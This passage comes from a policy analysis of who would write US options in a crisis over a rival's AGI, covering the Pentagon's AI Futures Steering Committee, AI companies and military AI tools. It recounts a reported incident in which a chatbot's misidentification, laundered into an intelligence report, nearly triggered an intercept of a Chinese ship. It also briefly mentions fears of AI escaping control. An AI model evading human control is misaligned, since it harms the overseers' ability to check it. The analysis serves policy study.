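Neither June document gives the Commerce Department much to do. The executive order only has other agencies consult Commerce's standards institute, which includes CAISI, and the memorandum does not mention the department. Some of CAISI's evaluation work may move to the NSA, though OpenAI and others in the industry have argued for keeping it in a civilian agency.

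### The AI companies

AI companies have no authority to plan an attack, but their engineers know the most about what it would achieve. They could estimate how long a lab would need to rebuild a damaged computing cluster and whether it could finish a training run with fewer chips. They could also tell a president how close their own models were to AGI, although even they find this hard to measure.

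American AI labs would probably suggest more electricity and money for themselves, tighter controls on Chinese labs, and action against customers who copy their models. An attack would remove a competitor, but China might retaliate against American data centers. A pause by both countries would cost the American labs revenue, though by late 2026 the heads of several leading labs had called for a slowdown.

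The Pentagon learned in early 2026 how much it depended on one company. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then cancelled its contract and turned to OpenAI, according to *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026). It also ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's technology in operations within six months. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal memo hinted at uses in nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare.

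Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the forces depend on. This protects the forces' tools in a crisis, but it does not give the government the companies' knowledge. For that, the memorandum orders work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts whom agencies could call on.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

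In December 2025 Congress created a Pentagon committee to think about AGI. The statute, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), told the secretary of defense to establish the AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other named members are:

- the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau
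- the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, and the comptroller
- the department's chief AI officer, whose office the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, with the same mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

The secretary can add representatives from other parts of the department. But the list names neither a combatant commander nor the under secretary for policy, so the people who would normally draft and review a war plan are not guaranteed a seat.

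Four of the committee's six tasks concern the Pentagon's own use of AI or the general direction of the technology: writing a policy for systems more advanced than today's, forecasting which technologies might lead to AGI, studying how such systems would affect commanders, and developing a strategy for adopting them with human control. A fifth is to assess how adversaries may use AI, including any pursuit of AGI.

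The sixth comes closest to crisis planning. The committee must analyze the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop "options and counter-artificial intelligence strategies to defend against such use". This covers defending against an AGI that a rival is using, but it's not clear that it covers stopping the rival from building one. The committee cannot order a command to write a plan for either. Lawfare notes that the statute does not define AGI, although an earlier draft did, so members would first have to agree on what they were planning for.

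The committee must meet at least once every three months, so with three months' warning, as in the illustration, it might meet only once. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump named four leaders of a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). They were Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and had no statutory authority or budget.

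The White House AI task force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Despite its name, it is not a military force. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that it is also to carry out the safety accord that six companies signed on 29 September. By early December its main public product was a set of deadlines. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

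Neither body has the publicly stated job of writing options for a president in a crisis. Several of the Force's leaders could still help quickly. Clayton oversees the analysis of foreign AI, Michael's Pentagon post gives him a seat on the steering committee, and Kupor's agency is setting up the reserve of outside experts. Ferguson's position is more awkward, because his commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose advice the Force would need.

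### AI tools in planning and intelligence

Whoever wrote the options would probably use AI. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a contract with the company Scale AI for Thunderforge, a system to help staffs draft plans and test them in simulations. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive it first.

The Pentagon went further in January 2026 with its AI Acceleration Strategy, which includes decision support for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out individual strikes. By September it was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok on a secure platform, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

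Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that during the Iran war, AI tools sifted satellite images, intercepted signals and other data and flagged possible targets for commanders. Indo-Pacific Command had also built AI into its headquarters work. Briefly's summary, *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust*, describes the command's move towards tools that can run on any company's model.

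These tools can shorten the first stage of planning. A staff that once wrote two courses of action in a day might now write ten, but nobody yet knows whether the ten would differ much. A system trained on old plans and doctrine may mostly rearrange existing options, as the Omaha planners did with the SIOP. Even with a faster draft, people would still have to train a crew, gain access to a network or locate a hidden copy of a model.

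### The Chinese ship

A false report can also reach commanders faster. In spring 2026, during the Iran war, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources.

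Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes how the report came about:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
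4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.

Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report and discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The military called off the interception. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

A late human review of the evidence was therefore the check that worked. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a rule required that review or someone became suspicious. If a rule required it, the system corrected its own mistake, but if it depended on someone's suspicion, the outcome was largely luck, like Arkhipov's presence on B-59. CNN found that military and intelligence organizations used different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

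The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. The chatbot's answer would have looked like something to check if it had appeared in a chat window, but in the usual format it looked like an analyst's work. People also seem to check less than they should. In research described by Defense One, Wharton researchers found that users of language models spend less and less time examining the results, and sometimes rely on an answer they know is wrong.

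An anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment, and a boarding might have ended without a shot. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, contrasts the incident, in which an analyst was supervising the chatbot, with the industry's fears of AI escaping control.

A similar mistake about a Chinese lab could be harder to catch. Officials could go back to the intelligence on the ship's cargo, but there may be no comparable record of how close a lab is to AGI. Asking several offices would help only if they worked differently. Suppose three analysts each misread a certain kind of document one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand, but that could rise to one time in ten if they all give the document to the same chatbot.

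Using models from several companies might reduce this problem if the models make different mistakes. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael as saying he wants all the companies' models because he needs "redundancy". He was talking about supply, but having several models could also help with checking one model's work against another's.

### The case for each author

Officers can argue that an option like Kaysen's 1961 raid is worth little until the people who would carry it out have worked on it. A command would at least find out if the tankers were in the wrong place or a cyber operation had no way into the network. This is a strong argument for letting the commands work out the military details. It is a weaker argument for letting them choose the goal, because being able to hit a building does not mean that hitting it would help.

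Civilian staffs can compare an attack with its alternatives and fit the plan to a political purpose, as they did with the quarantine of Cuba in 1962. The purpose is even less settled with AGI, and someone has to ask whether delaying a rival by a few months is worth a war. But civilians could easily design a plan that no force could carry out, or miss a technical error that an engineer would see at once.

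The companies' best argument for helping to write the options is that everyone else would be guessing about the technology. If a lab could resume its work within two weeks, both the general's strike plan and the diplomat's threat would rest on a false assumption. But the companies' engineers work for, and often own shares in, firms whose value depends on the decision. A Council on Foreign Relations article on Trump's June memorandum warns of "capture by a few firms". Government scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories could check some of the companies' claims. The laboratories have secure facilities and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and they do not sell AI products, but they probably have less experience of training the most advanced models.

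### A joint team

The obvious answer is to have these people write the options together. The table shows one way to divide the work so that no office checks its own claims.

| Question for the president | Who would draft the answer | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|
| How close is the lab? | Intelligence agencies | CAISI and outside scientists |
| How long would an attack delay it? | Company engineers and the commands' target planners | National laboratories |
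| Could American forces do it? | Combatant commands | The Joint Staff |
| What should Beijing agree to? | The State Department and the council's staff | Experts who would have to verify it |
| What would American labs have to do? | AI companies | The Commerce Department |

Such a team would be slow. If a draft passes through five offices and each keeps it for a day, a request made on Monday comes back on Friday, with no time to change anything. The offices could all read it at once, but then someone would have to settle their disagreements. Teams under pressure may do this by removing whatever any member dislikes, which would leave the president with a vague option.

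The work would also be harder to keep secret if more people knew about it. If, to use an invented figure, each person had a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given week, a group of 12 would have about an 11 percent chance of a leak that week, and a group of 60 about 45 percent. Company engineers would add to the risk because they would return to colleagues who would want to know where they had been.

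Neither drawback justifies leaving the work to a single command. The ship incident suggests that one person's error can spread far through a fast, closed process, and a day spent checking a claim is a small loss compared with an unnecessary war. The team could have a core of perhaps a dozen people, with others answering narrow technical questions without learning why. Members should be free to send the president separate options, as the CIA did in 2001.

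Most of the delay would come from finding people, getting them security clearances and teaching them one another's vocabulary. A president could have all of that done before a crisis, and exercises like RAND's would give the team practice. Neither section 1535 nor the public text of the June memorandum assigns anyone to assemble the team.
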